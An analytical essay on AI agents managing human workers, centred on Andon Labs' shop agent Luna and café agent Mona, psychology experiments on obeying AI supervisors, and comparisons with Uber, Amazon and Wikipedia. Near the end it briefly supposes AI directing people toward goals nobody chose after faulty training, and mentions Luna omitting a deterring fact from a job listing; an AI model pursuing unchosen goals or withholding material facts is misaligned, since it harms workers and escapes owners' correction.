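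Luna scheduled staff poorly. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* mentions another scheduling mistake on a Sunday. Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labor law, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized a report in The Decoder.

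The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months and pays $7,500 a month in rent. Rent accounts for about half of the loss, and bad buying decisions for some of the rest. For example, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The three-year lease costs $270,000 in total, which Luna's budget could not have covered without substantial profits, and Andon Labs says it did not expect any.

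*On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna, appeared on Andon Market's website thirteen days after the shop opened. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks. Luna has no body, so it asks staff to stock the shelves and move the furniture.

In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. Customers normally order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or a payment by app because staff had no authority to accept payment. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. Unlike an Amazon picker, who can't find an item when the storage system is down, this employee could see the mugs and could have handed them over,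 but was not allowed to sell them.

Luna is nonetheless an undemanding boss. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". According to The Hustle, Luna answered "no worries" when employees were late and gave them days off even if the shop had to close.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote the employee handbook six days before it hired the worker it later recommended dismissing. Under the handbook's attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

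The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Once, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. According to TechFeed, the employee also bought personal food on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Andon Labs says that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model does not remember last month's work as a person would, so an agent built on one keeps notes and files. The model can use these only if they are loaded into the text it is processing. Luna's policy therefore had no effect unless the agent looked it up, whereas a rule-based system checks its threshold every time someone clocks in.

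After some weeks, Andon Labs intervened and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the policy but at first suggested only a verbal warning. A researcher at the lab pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it proposed a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.

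People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and decided to dismiss the employee. Luna had advised that the employee hear the news in a conversation with a human, so a person delivered it.

Accounts differ on what happened before the lab stepped in. The Next Web reports that Luna had for months issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training. TechFeed cites an earlier write-up in which Andon Labs counted 27 unexcused late arrivals at its San Francisco shop and its Stockholm café, none of which led to a warning. The two accounts might cover different periods. Whether Luna gave warnings matters because someone who had heard "no worries" many times, and had never received a written warning, could reasonably think that being late was acceptable.

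It is also hard to say whose decision this was. Luna wrote the policy and recommended the penalty, which is more than Amazon's quota system did. But the lab raised the subject, corrected Luna's first answer and approved the second. It also hinted at the answer by asking about "fit", although its correction about earlier warnings was factual. So the case is still closer to authority by proxy than the headlines suggested. According to Amazon's lawyer, dismissals there went ahead unless a supervisor stepped in, whereas Luna's recommendation had no effect until a human acted on it.

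Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. That seems right. The remaining employee told Pirate Wires that the colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with, and he was more worried about the shop's finances than about the dismissal.

### The same case before seven models

Andon Labs then gave the same scenario to seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and the other two evidently gave mixed answers. More capable models tended to choose dismissal more consistently. Someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model notorious for agreeing too readily with its users, would not fire anyone. The lab then tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

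Three runs per model are too few to rank the models precisely, though the broad difference between them is probably real. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time will do so in all three runs about half the time, and a model that recommends it 20% of the time, as GPT-4o did, has the same chance of never recommending it. The test also doesn't measure whether any of the models would have acted without a prompt, which Luna failed to do.

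The lab also replayed the search for a replacement. Luna had found an applicant who had changed jobs often, which it took as a sign of broad experience. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the references but gave the applicant a paid trial shift, then again recommended hiring the applicant, as did 17 of the 21 replays. The lab then required at least one successful reference check. Luna couldn't get one, so the applicant did not get the job.

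The models were therefore lenient with both applicants and employees, at least until someone gave them a reason to be strict. Petersson doesn't expect this leniency to last. He told reporters that companies are training models to be "more ruthless" in pursuing goals, and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

### Who employs the staff

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff at Andon Market. It guarantees their pay and says they have full legal protections. When it launched the store, the company wrote that "for now," "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

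Under this arrangement, an employee with a grievance knows which company to take to court, unlike workers on RentAHuman. The arrangement also put people between the agent's recommendation and the employee. However, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the lab says it steps in only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. An employee who merely thinks a decision is harsh or mistaken may have no one but Luna to appeal to. In California, "full legal protections" also don't normally require an employer to have a good reason for dismissing someone.

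Mona, an AI agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, posted the job advertisements, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Swedish law requires employers to have objective grounds for dismissing permanent staff. Fortune reports that the café passed a labor inspection.

Mona manages people much as Luna does. Together, they approved all 26 requests for time off. Mona's judgment about the work was no better than Luna's. In its first week of ordering supplies, it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When staff pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see such purchases.

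The egg incident shows how much an agent may depend on its staff for knowledge as well as physical work. The baristas could give Mona information it lacked, and it changed its decision when they did. Amazon's rate calculation gives pickers no way to explain that an item was heavy. It probably also helped that the baristas had little to fear from Mona, which had never given anyone a warning.

### What changes when the manager can talk

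Most complaints about algorithmic management concern software that can't respond to what workers say. Language-model managers can, but they have other defects, as this table shows. "Case" refers to what happened at Andon Labs' two businesses.

| Feature | Rule-based system | Language-model manager | Effect on contestability | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Applies a fixed threshold or formula | Can weigh circumstances, or overlook its own rule | Gain if it has the facts | Case |
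| Explanation | Standard message or none | Answers questions, sometimes wrongly | Small gain | Case and reasoning |
| Negotiation | None | Can grant exceptions on request | Gain, perhaps temporary | Case |
| Persuasion | Fixed messages and bonuses | Can tailor an argument to one person | Loss | Mostly reasoning |
| Memory | Logs everything it measures | Can lose rules and records, then find them again | Loss | Case |
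| Consistency | Same input gives the same result until the company changes the rule | Varies between models and between runs | Loss | The lab's replays |
| Range of tasks | Usually a few functions | Everything from hiring to dismissal | Loss unless someone else hears appeals | Case |
| Cost | Very low per decision | Low per conversation | Could go either way | Reasoning |

The most obvious benefit of a language-model manager is discretion. It could read a picker's message about a broken conveyor belt and excuse the low rate without waiting for a human. But a fixed rule gives workers something definite to dispute, since they can argue that a scan was missing or a break was wrongly logged. A judgment that a worker isn't "the right fit" is much harder to disprove.

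Explanations have a similar weakness. Luna's staff can ask why it made a decision and get an answer at once, which few deactivated drivers can do. But when Luna first recommended a verbal warning, it did not take the earlier formal conversations into account. If the employee had asked why then, the answer would probably have sounded as reasonable as the later case for dismissal. The researcher could correct Luna because the lab had the full record. Workers need access to the same record, or they can't tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one. The Platform Work Directive requires a written reply within two weeks. A language model could write one in seconds without giving the real reason.

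Workers have negotiated successfully so far, and people can evidently win concessions from AI managers just by asking. Luna even offered to lend someone money, according to The Hustle. An earlier agent, Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom in an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

Luna's staff have some leverage, since the shop has to close when none of them come in. But Luna made these concessions mainly because it tends to agree, not because of that leverage, and a company can reduce that tendency by changing the instructions or the model. An owner losing $15,000 a month has a strong reason to do so.

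A manager that can talk to workers can also try to persuade them. Uber's app can offer a bonus or repeat a pop-up, but a language-model manager could learn that one employee responds to praise and another worries about letting colleagues down. There is no sign that Luna did this. The closest it came was choosing to omit from the job listing a fact that might have deterred applicants. Experiments on whether people obey AI supervisors test the manager's influence more directly. If a manager is persuasive enough, workers may drop justified complaints, and the lack of appeals will look like satisfaction.

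### Promises, memory and a change of model

Luna's poor memory helped the employee at first, but after the search the agent cited lateness that it had let pass at the time. Amazon's system is harsher from day to day, but a picker with a low rate sees that rate on a screen during the shift. Luna's employee had much less warning, unless the reports of earlier formal conversations are right.

Memory also determines whether employees can rely on a manager's promises. Suppose an agent promises an employee a later bonus for covering unpopular Sunday shifts now. Economists call this a relational contract. No court would enforce it, so it holds only while each side expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Li, Li and Zhang built a model on this idea in 2026.

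Suppose a shop has informally promised an employee $500, and the employee's goodwill is worth $100 a month to the shop after the cost of any later bonuses. (Both figures are invented.) Breaking the promise would permanently end that goodwill. If the relationship has a 90% chance of surviving each month, the shop can expect nine more months of goodwill on average, worth $900, so it does better to pay. If the chance is 80%, it can expect only four months, worth $400, so it does better to keep the $500.

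A rule-based system can't easily take part in such an arrangement, because it rewards only what its designers chose to measure. A language-model manager could notice that someone had helped a confused customer or stayed late to clean up, and promise something in return, which would be an improvement on rewarding a pick rate. But the promise is worth less if the agent may lose its notes or the company may replace the model before the bonus is due, because the employee may then have to ask the company to honor a promise that nobody there remembers making.

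Luna's history suggests that such changes are frequent. The Next Web reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed report that it ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on December 2, shows a screen in the shop with the name Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs most likely upgraded the agent at least twice in eight months.

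The staff's manager kept its name and phone number. But the seven-model test showed that different models can treat the same record differently, so an upgrade could make a lenient manager strict overnight. An employer can also change a formula without notice, as Uber did with its pay. Workers can look for the new pattern when a formula changes, but they might learn that a language model has changed only when one of them is refused a day off.

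A company can reduce this problem by testing a new model on old cases before putting it in charge, much as Andon Labs did after the dismissal. It could also keep the attendance rule in ordinary software, which would have issued a warning at the third late arrival, and use the language model only to review excuses. Warnings would then be predictable, and a worker who was late because of a cancelled train could contest one as soon as it arrived.

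### One agent with many jobs, and copies of real managers

Rule-based systems usually handle only part of a manager's job, and at Amazon a person on the floor still listens to workers' excuses. Luna wrote the handbook, watched the cameras, kept the attendance record and recommended the penalty, so an employee who appeals to Luna is asking it to review its own rules, evidence and recommendation. The lab's review was the only separate check at Andon Market, and it was not very independent because the lab itself had raised the question of whether the employee was a good fit.

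Another design gives the software the identity of a particular person. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), published at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, examines "manager clone agents", which imitate a real manager's voice, appearance, conversational style and way of making decisions. A clone could attend a meeting or answer questions while the manager does something else. The study distinguishes clones from rigid algorithms because they can offer personal support, and from other AI agents because they carry the symbolic authority of a specific person.

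Having a real manager behind the clone helps workers who want to contest a decision. If the clone refuses a day off, the employee can go to the manager it imitates, who can presumably overrule it. At Andon Market, staff have to work out which person at the lab would listen. But the manager could just as easily blame the clone for an unpopular decision, or defend the decision without looking at the facts. Employees also need to know whether the manager or the clone wrote a message. The study raises the concern that someone could use a clone to steal a manager's identity, and an employee who followed a fake instruction might have trouble proving that it looked genuine. These are inferences about possible workplaces, since the study does not follow staff who worked under a clone for months.

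Cost will affect how widely companies use either design. A shop with three employees can hardly afford a full-time human manager, and careful appeals are expensive for a firm with thousands. A language-model manager could give every worker a patient, hour-long hearing for far less than a person's hourly wage. Workers would benefit from this if the agent could reverse the decision or had to pass the case to someone who could.

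But the same low cost applies to watching people. No human manager has time to study all the footage from a shop's cameras, and an owner would rarely pay someone to do it. If an agent can do it for a few dollars a day, small employers could monitor their staff about as closely as Amazon does, without Amazon's scanners or engineers. Luna's note about the employee with the phone is a minor example. An employee's ability to contest such a note would depend on being able to see the footage too.

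## Experiments on whether people obey AI supervisors

One of Luna's employees ignored instructions and kept the job until Andon Labs stepped in, so Andon Market is a poor guide to whether people obey an AI boss that enforces its instructions. Psychologists have tested this more directly by giving people the same instruction from a human or an AI supervisor and measuring how far they follow it. Whether people obey affects how much leverage they would keep when carrying out work for AI systems. If they resist orders from software more than orders from a person, a company that hands management over to AI gives up some control of its staff.

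### A pay cut for a single parent

Four experiments published in 2023 had 1,701 participants in total, who came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and earned about a dollar each.

In the first experiment, people imagined that they were human resources officers at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant with a two-year-old child and a salary of $38,500. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them that Jamie, as a single parent, would probably miss more work than other employees, and that the cut should therefore be $4,151. They then gave a final figure. For some participants, the supervisor was a human senior HR specialist called Alex Davie, and for the rest it was an AI program called CompNet. Both supervisors supposedly controlled the participants' evaluations, promotions and raises. A separate group of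 151 people rated the instruction as plainly wrong.

The researchers measured how far each participant moved toward the supervisor's figure:

adherence = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (supervisor's figure − first figure)

A participant who ignores the supervisor scores 0, and one who adopts the supervisor's figure scores 1. The average was 0.31 for the human supervisor, Alex Davie, and 0.24 for the AI supervisor, CompNet. Someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 and then moved by the average amount would have ended at a cut of about $1,977 under the human and $1,756 under the AI. Jamie would lose about $221 less under the AI than under the human, but $756 more than if the participant had ignored the AI.

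The difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.24). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random participant with the human boss would have been more obedient than a random participant from the other group about 57% of the time.

In the fourth experiment, participants believed that a stranger would receive the bonus they recommended, up to a dollar, for a short concentration task. The supervisor wrote in a chat window that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted, and suggested 8 cents. Adherence was 0.40 for the human supervisor and 0.29 for the AI (d = 0.29). On average, a participant who first offered 50 cents would have cut this to 33 cents for the human supervisor and 38 cents for the AI.

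This result makes the first one more believable, but obedience may not fully explain it. Participants could earn up to 20 cents for correctly predicting the stranger's performance, and the supervisor's message was itself a prediction. Some of those who moved toward 8 cents may have done so because they believed the message.

### Does a boss need a mind?

The researchers' main explanation is perceived mind, the extent to which people think a supervisor can plan, reason and feel. Participants saw less mind in CompNet than in Alex Davie, and those who saw more mind in their supervisor obeyed more. The other two experiments tested whether seeing more mind caused people to obey more.

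One experiment varied the description of the human supervisor, Alex Davie. Some participants read that he was empathetic and good at thinking ahead, and others that he struggled with both. Adherence was 0.42 for the capable Alex and 0.26 for the limited Alex, which was about the same as for CompNet (0.27).

The other experiment compared two versions of the AI. One had a human name, a human-sounding voice and a supposed ability to feel emotions, while the other had a robotic voice and no emotions. Participants attributed more of a mind to the first version, but adherence was 0.27 for both, compared with 0.37 for a human supervisor.

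Participants therefore obeyed the human less when he was presented as having less of a mind, but presenting the AI as having more of one did not increase obedience. The researchers suggest that people blame a more humanlike AI more when it does something wrong, which could cancel out any gain. A simpler explanation for the result with Alex is that participants may have doubted the judgment of a manager who can't plan ahead, without thinking about his mind. Perceived mind is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed.

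In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, the gap between obedience to the human and obedience to the AI was larger among people who said they normally obey their bosses without question, and among older and more experienced workers. Perhaps they learned to defer to people and don't automatically extend that habit to software. If so, workers who start their careers under software might not be as reluctant to obey it.

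### Advice to be generous

*Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments in China in which an imaginary supervisor encouraged people to volunteer, donate or walk for charity. They used the same measure of adherence as the previous set of experiments, so the results can be compared, although the tasks and participants differed.

| What the supervisor asked for | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
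|---|---|---|
| Larger pay cut for a single parent, in writing | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| The same, by voice message | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Very low bonus for a stranger | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 416 hours a year of environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 14,000 steps a day for a disability charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Donation to a team member in difficulty | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Donation toward surgery for a colleague's child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
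| 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42, or 0.62 for a more humanlike AI |

People followed the AI less in every row. AI supervisors seem to have had less influence in general, for good or ill. The participants in China were less willing to help a sick child when the suggestion came from an AI, so the pay-cut results may not be a sign that workers will refuse when software orders something cruel.

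The generosity scores warrant some skepticism because the volunteering was hypothetical. People with a human supervisor moved two-thirds of the way toward volunteering 416 hours a year, which would take eight hours every weekend. In that first experiment, the gap between human and AI supervisors also lost statistical significance once Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI. The supervisors only made recommendations, and the one about walking included a reminder that people were free to choose.

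Xu and colleagues prefer a different explanation, evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged. People may donate because they don't want their manager to think badly of them, and they worry less about being judged by an algorithm. In the experiment that tested perceived mind as an explanation, overall ratings of mind did not account for the gap, although ratings of one component, the ability to communicate, accounted for some of it. Fear of judgment accounted for only about a tenth of the gap in that experiment.

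A later experiment provides better evidence because it manipulated the fear of evaluation. Some participants read that the supervisor would include their donation to earthquake relief in a personal evaluation report, and others read that the supervisor would evaluate only their job performance. When the donation counted, adherence was 0.72 for the human supervisor and 0.50 for the AI supervisor. When it didn't, adherence did not differ significantly between the two.

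Another result from the same experiment matters more for real jobs. Adherence averaged 0.26 when the donation did not count and 0.61 when it did. How the supervisor would use the information therefore affected adherence more than whether the supervisor was human, even though the evaluation was imaginary.

### Supervisors that can hold a conversation

The AI supervisors in these experiments had little in common with Luna. CompNet was a name, a short description and a few scripted messages. Xu and colleagues submitted their paper in January 2024, and the AI supervisors in it, with names like "Algorithm CSD300", sent an email and did not reply to anyone. Participants who resisted were not asked why or persuaded a second time. By contrast, the agent that hired a reporter through RentAHuman to deliver flowers sent ten messages by the next day.

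There is some evidence that people would obey an AI supervisor more if it seemed more human. In the children's home experiment, half of those with an AI supervisor read about "CyBer" in the third person, and half read an introduction that began, "Hi! I'm Archie." This small change raised adherence from 0.42 to 0.62, closing two-thirds of the gap with the human supervisor. A current language model can also remember the employee's last shift, answer objections and sound concerned. If people discount AI supervisors partly because they seem unable to communicate, that reason no longer applies.

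But the pay-cut experiments found no benefit from a human name and voice. The two results may be compatible, since friendliness is pleasant in an AI that asks for help at a children's home but creepy in one that tries to punish a single parent. Li and Bitterly found in *AI Managers May Be Efficient* that workers trust AI managers less than human ones because AI managers seem less benevolent, and they argue that this holds even for an AI that acts and speaks exactly like a person. But their evidence is about trust, and people often obey bosses they don't trust.

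Most orders at work have no moral content. A warehouse picker sent to aisle seven isn't weighing anybody's welfare, and software may have an advantage over human supervisors in giving such orders. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which people conformed more to an AI than to a human when counting things, but more to a human when interpreting images. They were conforming to information rather than to orders, but an app's claim that a route is the fastest works in much the same way.

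AI could even make harmful orders easier to follow. The review *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* concludes that people often blame AI for their own immoral behavior. An HR officer who cuts Jamie's pay can say the system recommended it, much as the banker in an earlier case explained loan refusals that a system had decided. Participants in the pay-cut experiments had to justify their decisions to researchers or the supervisor, but never to Jamie, so the experiments could not test how useful this excuse would be.

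### Tests closer to real work

The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes a small trial at Student Marketing Agency, whose student employees work remotely. One group had a human manager, another had an AI manager made by the American company Inspira, and a third had both. The AI helped people plan their schedules, checked their timekeeping, sent reminders and answered questions about work.

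| | Human manager | AI manager | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned the workday in advance | 45% | 44% | 72% |
| Logged in on time | 44% | 42% | 46% |

Participants appeared to obey the human and the AI equally, while the human-AI pair did much better on planning but hardly any better on punctuality. The trial covered only 27 people, including a senior manager. If the groups were equal in size, each had nine members, and one person who switched from never planning to always planning would raise a group's figure by 11 percentage points. Two or three diligent students could therefore account for the pair's advantage on planning.

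Inspira also helped to run the trial of its own product. Grensing-Pophal's *Is There Management Potential for AI?* describes what appears to be the same trial but gives quite different figures for planning, 74% for the AI and 60% for the human. The two accounts may use different measures or periods. Neither is strong enough to show that people obey AI and human managers equally. The trial does suggest that people will often follow an AI's instructions on something harmless, and that they often ignore human managers too.

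*When Bots Evaluate Humans*, published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026, is a study of old Wikipedia debates, not an experiment. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026), Ostern, Thatcher and colleagues examined the introduction of ClueBot NG, a program that began removing spam, profanity and false information from articles in 2010. The bot caught about 70% of vandalism, but it could also overrule honest contributors.

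The contributors objected. They couldn't change the bot, but they could complain to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, and the committee could go back to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and error rates fell over time.

Wikipedia's bot was much easier to contest than Uber's or Amazon's systems. It couldn't discuss its decisions with anyone, but a public approval process gave contributors a say over its powers. Thatcher concludes that "human voice still matters", and it evidently did on Wikipedia. Warehouse workers who dislike a new scanner have no comparable committee. Wikipedia also depends on volunteers, who lose no income if they quit.

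Another study, at a large shrimp farm in China, could show what workers do when a human boss and an AI disagree. Chen (2026), in *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations*, registered a field experiment planned to run from July 1 to November 1, 2026. Workers receive an AI forecast recommending when to harvest each pond, and their managers see the same recommendation. At some randomly chosen ponds, workers can also ask a chatbot to explain it. Chen records whether workers follow the manager's instruction on days when it conflicts with the AI's advice. No results seem to be out yet.

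The experiment measures obedience to the human manager, so it can't show whether people obey an AI boss. It is more relevant to whether a chatbot gives workers leverage with their manager. A worker who thinks the manager is harvesting too early usually has only an opinion, and the chatbot could add a forecast and a list of reasons to support it. The chatbot might also make workers more obedient by explaining why the manager's decision makes sense. The registration allows for both possibilities.

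The study may be too small to tell them apart, because only 12 ponds or groups of ponds are planned. All the workers also get the forecast, so the random assignment can show what the chatbot adds but not the effect of the forecast alone.

### Obeying a boss you don't want

People's opinions of AI bosses are much clearer than their behavior. In August 2026, after covering Luna's role in the dismissal at Andon Market, a technology newsletter asked its readers whether they would work for an AI boss. According to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* (2026), 85.4% said no, 13.4% said maybe, if there were human oversight and a right to appeal, and 1.3% were willing to judge the boss by results. Readers who answer such polls aren't typical workers, and these readers were answering a hypothetical question rather than turning down an actual job.

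Li and Bitterly surveyed 400 food delivery riders in the Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Linyi. For half of the riders, an algorithm assigned orders, imposed fines and suspensions, and decided dismissals without human involvement. The others used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, corrected unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties.

Riders saw management by algorithm alone as less benevolent, which is unsurprising because the human managers gave the other group useful help. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of having no human manager from the effect of having less help. A follow-up experiment, in which American employees imagined the two kinds of boss with the same pay and monitoring, avoids some of this problem. As for obedience, the riders with no human manager were still delivering food, so they could follow the algorithm's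 orders while thinking poorly of it.

Approval can also depend on what people get out of the arrangement. Trinity College Dublin's *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers* describes an experiment in which participants had no strong initial preference between human and AI managers. After each manager gave one team member an award, the winners rated their managers as more trustworthy, competent and fair, and the others rated them lower. The employee who told Pirate Wires that working for Luna was the easiest job he had ever had may also have been judging his boss by what he got out of the job.

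### Refusal when the rent depends on it

Participants in the pay-cut experiments lost nothing by defying the supervisor. The scenario mentioned promotions and raises, but participants received their one-dollar payment whatever they decided about Jamie.

Suppose that a real HR officer earns $4,000 a month and thinks that refusing the order would raise the risk of dismissal by ten percentage points. If finding another job would take three months, the expected loss of wages is $1,200. (These figures are invented.) An officer who finds the order only mildly distasteful will probably comply whether the supervisor is a human or an AI, and one who finds it appalling may refuse either. The type of supervisor matters only for people close to the point of refusing, and there may not be many of them.

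The small gap in the laboratory could therefore shrink or vanish in a job that people need. It should persist most among workers who can refuse at little risk, such as those with savings, scarce skills or strong protection against dismissal. On this view, workers can act on their reluctance to obey software only if they already have some leverage.

Refusing also requires knowing what the order is for. CompNet's stated reason for the larger cut was that Jamie was a single parent. A real system might send only the figure, leaving the officer as uninformed as the data workers who labeled drone images without knowing why.

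The experiments also asked people to make one decision and enter a number, whereas workers deal with a boss hundreds of times and can do more than comply or refuse. Some of Amazon's warehouse workers met their targets by tricking the scanners, and a researcher looking only at their rates would call them obedient. An AI manager with cameras might detect more of these tricks, and the monitoring would presumably increase the fear of judgment that Xu and colleagues studied.

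It is hard to guess how obedience would change over months. People might get used to an AI supervisor and treat its instructions as routine, or they might learn to ignore it after mistakes like Mona's over the 120 eggs the café couldn't cook. The experiments with imaginary supervisors were all too short for participants to learn whether their supervisor was any good.

The researchers also assigned supervisors at random instead of letting people choose, which is the right way to isolate the effect of a supervisor being an AI. But in real workplaces, people who can't stand an AI manager will tend to quit or never apply, if they can afford to. Even among the newsletter's readers, about one in seven would at least consider the job, and a small shop like Andon Market needs only a few such people.

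## What the cases share and where the analogy with future AI fails

People who dislike an AI boss can refuse to work for one only if they can find other work. The workplaces examined so far differ in how easily workers could find other work, and in other ways that might explain what happened to the workers. The table leaves out Proposition 22, which is a law about platform drivers, and the obedience experiments, whose participants had no job to lose.

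| Workers | Who sets the goal | Legal employer | Can they leave? | Can they contest decisions? | Do they know the purpose? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | Uber | None in the US; UK drivers have some employment rights | Yes, but there are few rival apps | Slowly, through the app or the courts | Yes | Strong: years of pay data and litigation |
| Amazon warehouse workers | Amazon | Amazon | Yes, if there are other jobs nearby | Often on the spot, if a manager is sympathetic | Yes | Moderate: interviews and legal documents |
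| Data labelers | A client, often anonymous | Usually none, sometimes an outsourcing company | Yes, but many need the money | Rarely | Often not | Moderate: interviews, contracts, small surveys |
| Workers whose recorded work trains AI | An employer or platform | Varies | Yes, but their recordings stay behind | Seldom; Meta's staff won some exemptions | Sometimes | Strong on productivity, weak on job losses |
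| People on RentAHuman | Usually a person, occasionally an agent | None | Yes, after each task | A site administrator reviews disputes | They know the task, not always the reason | Weak: listings and a few reporters' accounts |
| Andon Market staff | Andon Labs, with Luna choosing the details | Andon Labs | Yes | By asking Luna; the lab reviews dismissals | Yes | Weak: one shop, mostly in the lab's own words |

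### Patterns and exceptions

Workers who are easy to replace have little leverage in all of these cases, whatever software manages them. Uber's pay system, a labeling platform and an agent on RentAHuman work very differently, but when someone refuses a task from any of them, it usually goes to someone else. Meta monitored its employees more closely than most drivers are monitored, recording their keystrokes, yet they won concessions in about two months, probably because the company needed their skills. This weakens the claim that workers lose leverage because software manages them. The software seems to matter mainly because it gives a company cheap access to a large pool of substitutes.

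How well workers can contest a decision depends on whether they can reach someone with the power to change it. Amazon's pickers are among the most closely timed workers in the table, but they can get a record corrected in a minute if their manager believes them. Uber's American drivers, who choose their own hours, typically have to write to call-center staff who can change very little.

Not knowing the purpose of the work is less common than the image of humans as hands might suggest. Drivers, pickers and shop staff know what their work is for. Data labelers often don't, because clients and platforms withhold the information. The customer-support case is a positive exception, since newcomers with the AI tool solved more problems and quit less often.

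The evidence is weakest for the cases that most resemble the predicted future. In *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, Konjen (2025) explains that Uber remains an example because it is one of the earliest and most studied cases, not because it is still cutting-edge. Any forecast based on the available cases therefore relies heavily on older, simpler systems, which differ from future AI in at least four ways.

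### Goals that no one chose

Uber's pay system and Amazon's quota serve the companies that run them. A future AI system might direct people toward a goal that nobody chose, for example because its training went wrong. Workers would then lose their most useful target, since almost every victory in these cases came from pressure on people or companies. A Dutch court ordered Uber to pay penalties, California's Legislature passed a law letting drivers unionize, and Google's employees embarrassed their executives over Project Maven. An AI system without an owner might have no reputation to protect and no assets for a court to seize, so in this respect the future could be worse than the cases suggest.

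Such a system would still need bank accounts, premises and computers, and the law could make whoever supplies them responsible for how the system treats workers. Andon Labs, for instance, is the legal employer of Luna's staff, even though Luna makes most of the decisions. But this works only if the responsible company can change the system or switch it off. Otherwise the company would pay the fines while the treatment continued.

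The difference between today's systems and future AI is also a matter of degree. Stark and Vanden Broeck, in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, reject the idea that companies can rely on software agents to do exactly what they want. Developers train AI agents instead of programming them, and the more autonomous the agents are, the less closely they follow instructions. Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written. That is very different from pursuing a goal of its own, but it already means that the owner's wishes don't fully explain how the staff fared.

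### Leaving for another boss

A driver can work for two apps, and a warehouse picker can quit. If AI systems directed most work, people who left one job might find the same kind of boss in the next. That future could be worse than the cases suggest, because even a weak threat to leave limits how badly a company can treat people.

Workers' threat to leave a platform is often weak already. Hunt's *Algorithmic Taylorism* cites Human Rights Watch figures that give Uber 76% of the American ride-hailing market and DoorDash 67% of food delivery. A driver who leaves Uber loses access to about three-quarters of the business, though fewer drivers may be competing for the rest.

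AI direction wouldn't necessarily take away workers' choice of employer. People who change jobs today usually swap one human boss for another, and they still benefit because employers have to compete for them. Firms with AI managers could also compete for workers, so the number of independent employers matters more than how many of them use AI.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that employers would be independent. When Andon Labs replayed its search for a new employee with seven AI models, all 21 runs recommended hiring the same applicant. Models that agree this closely could also lead every employer to reject the same person, although they gave differing recommendations about the dismissal. Employers kept workers from changing jobs even before software existed. In early industrial Britain, according to the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), factory owners agreed not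 to hire workers who had quit other employers in the area.

### Systems that workers can fool

Amazon's pickers scanned printed barcodes to save themselves a walk, and drivers at an airport raised fares by logging off together. A more capable AI system with cameras would probably notice the barcodes and might also recognize a coordinated log-off. Workers would then lose some rest and a little control over their day.

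But a system too narrow to notice workers' tricks usually also misses a broken conveyor belt. A more capable one could detect the breakdown and excuse the slow hour it caused. Workers would also lose less power than it might seem if their tricks stopped working, because the tricks never lowered the quota. More capable software could therefore make daily treatment fairer or harsher, depending on what the owner wants from it.

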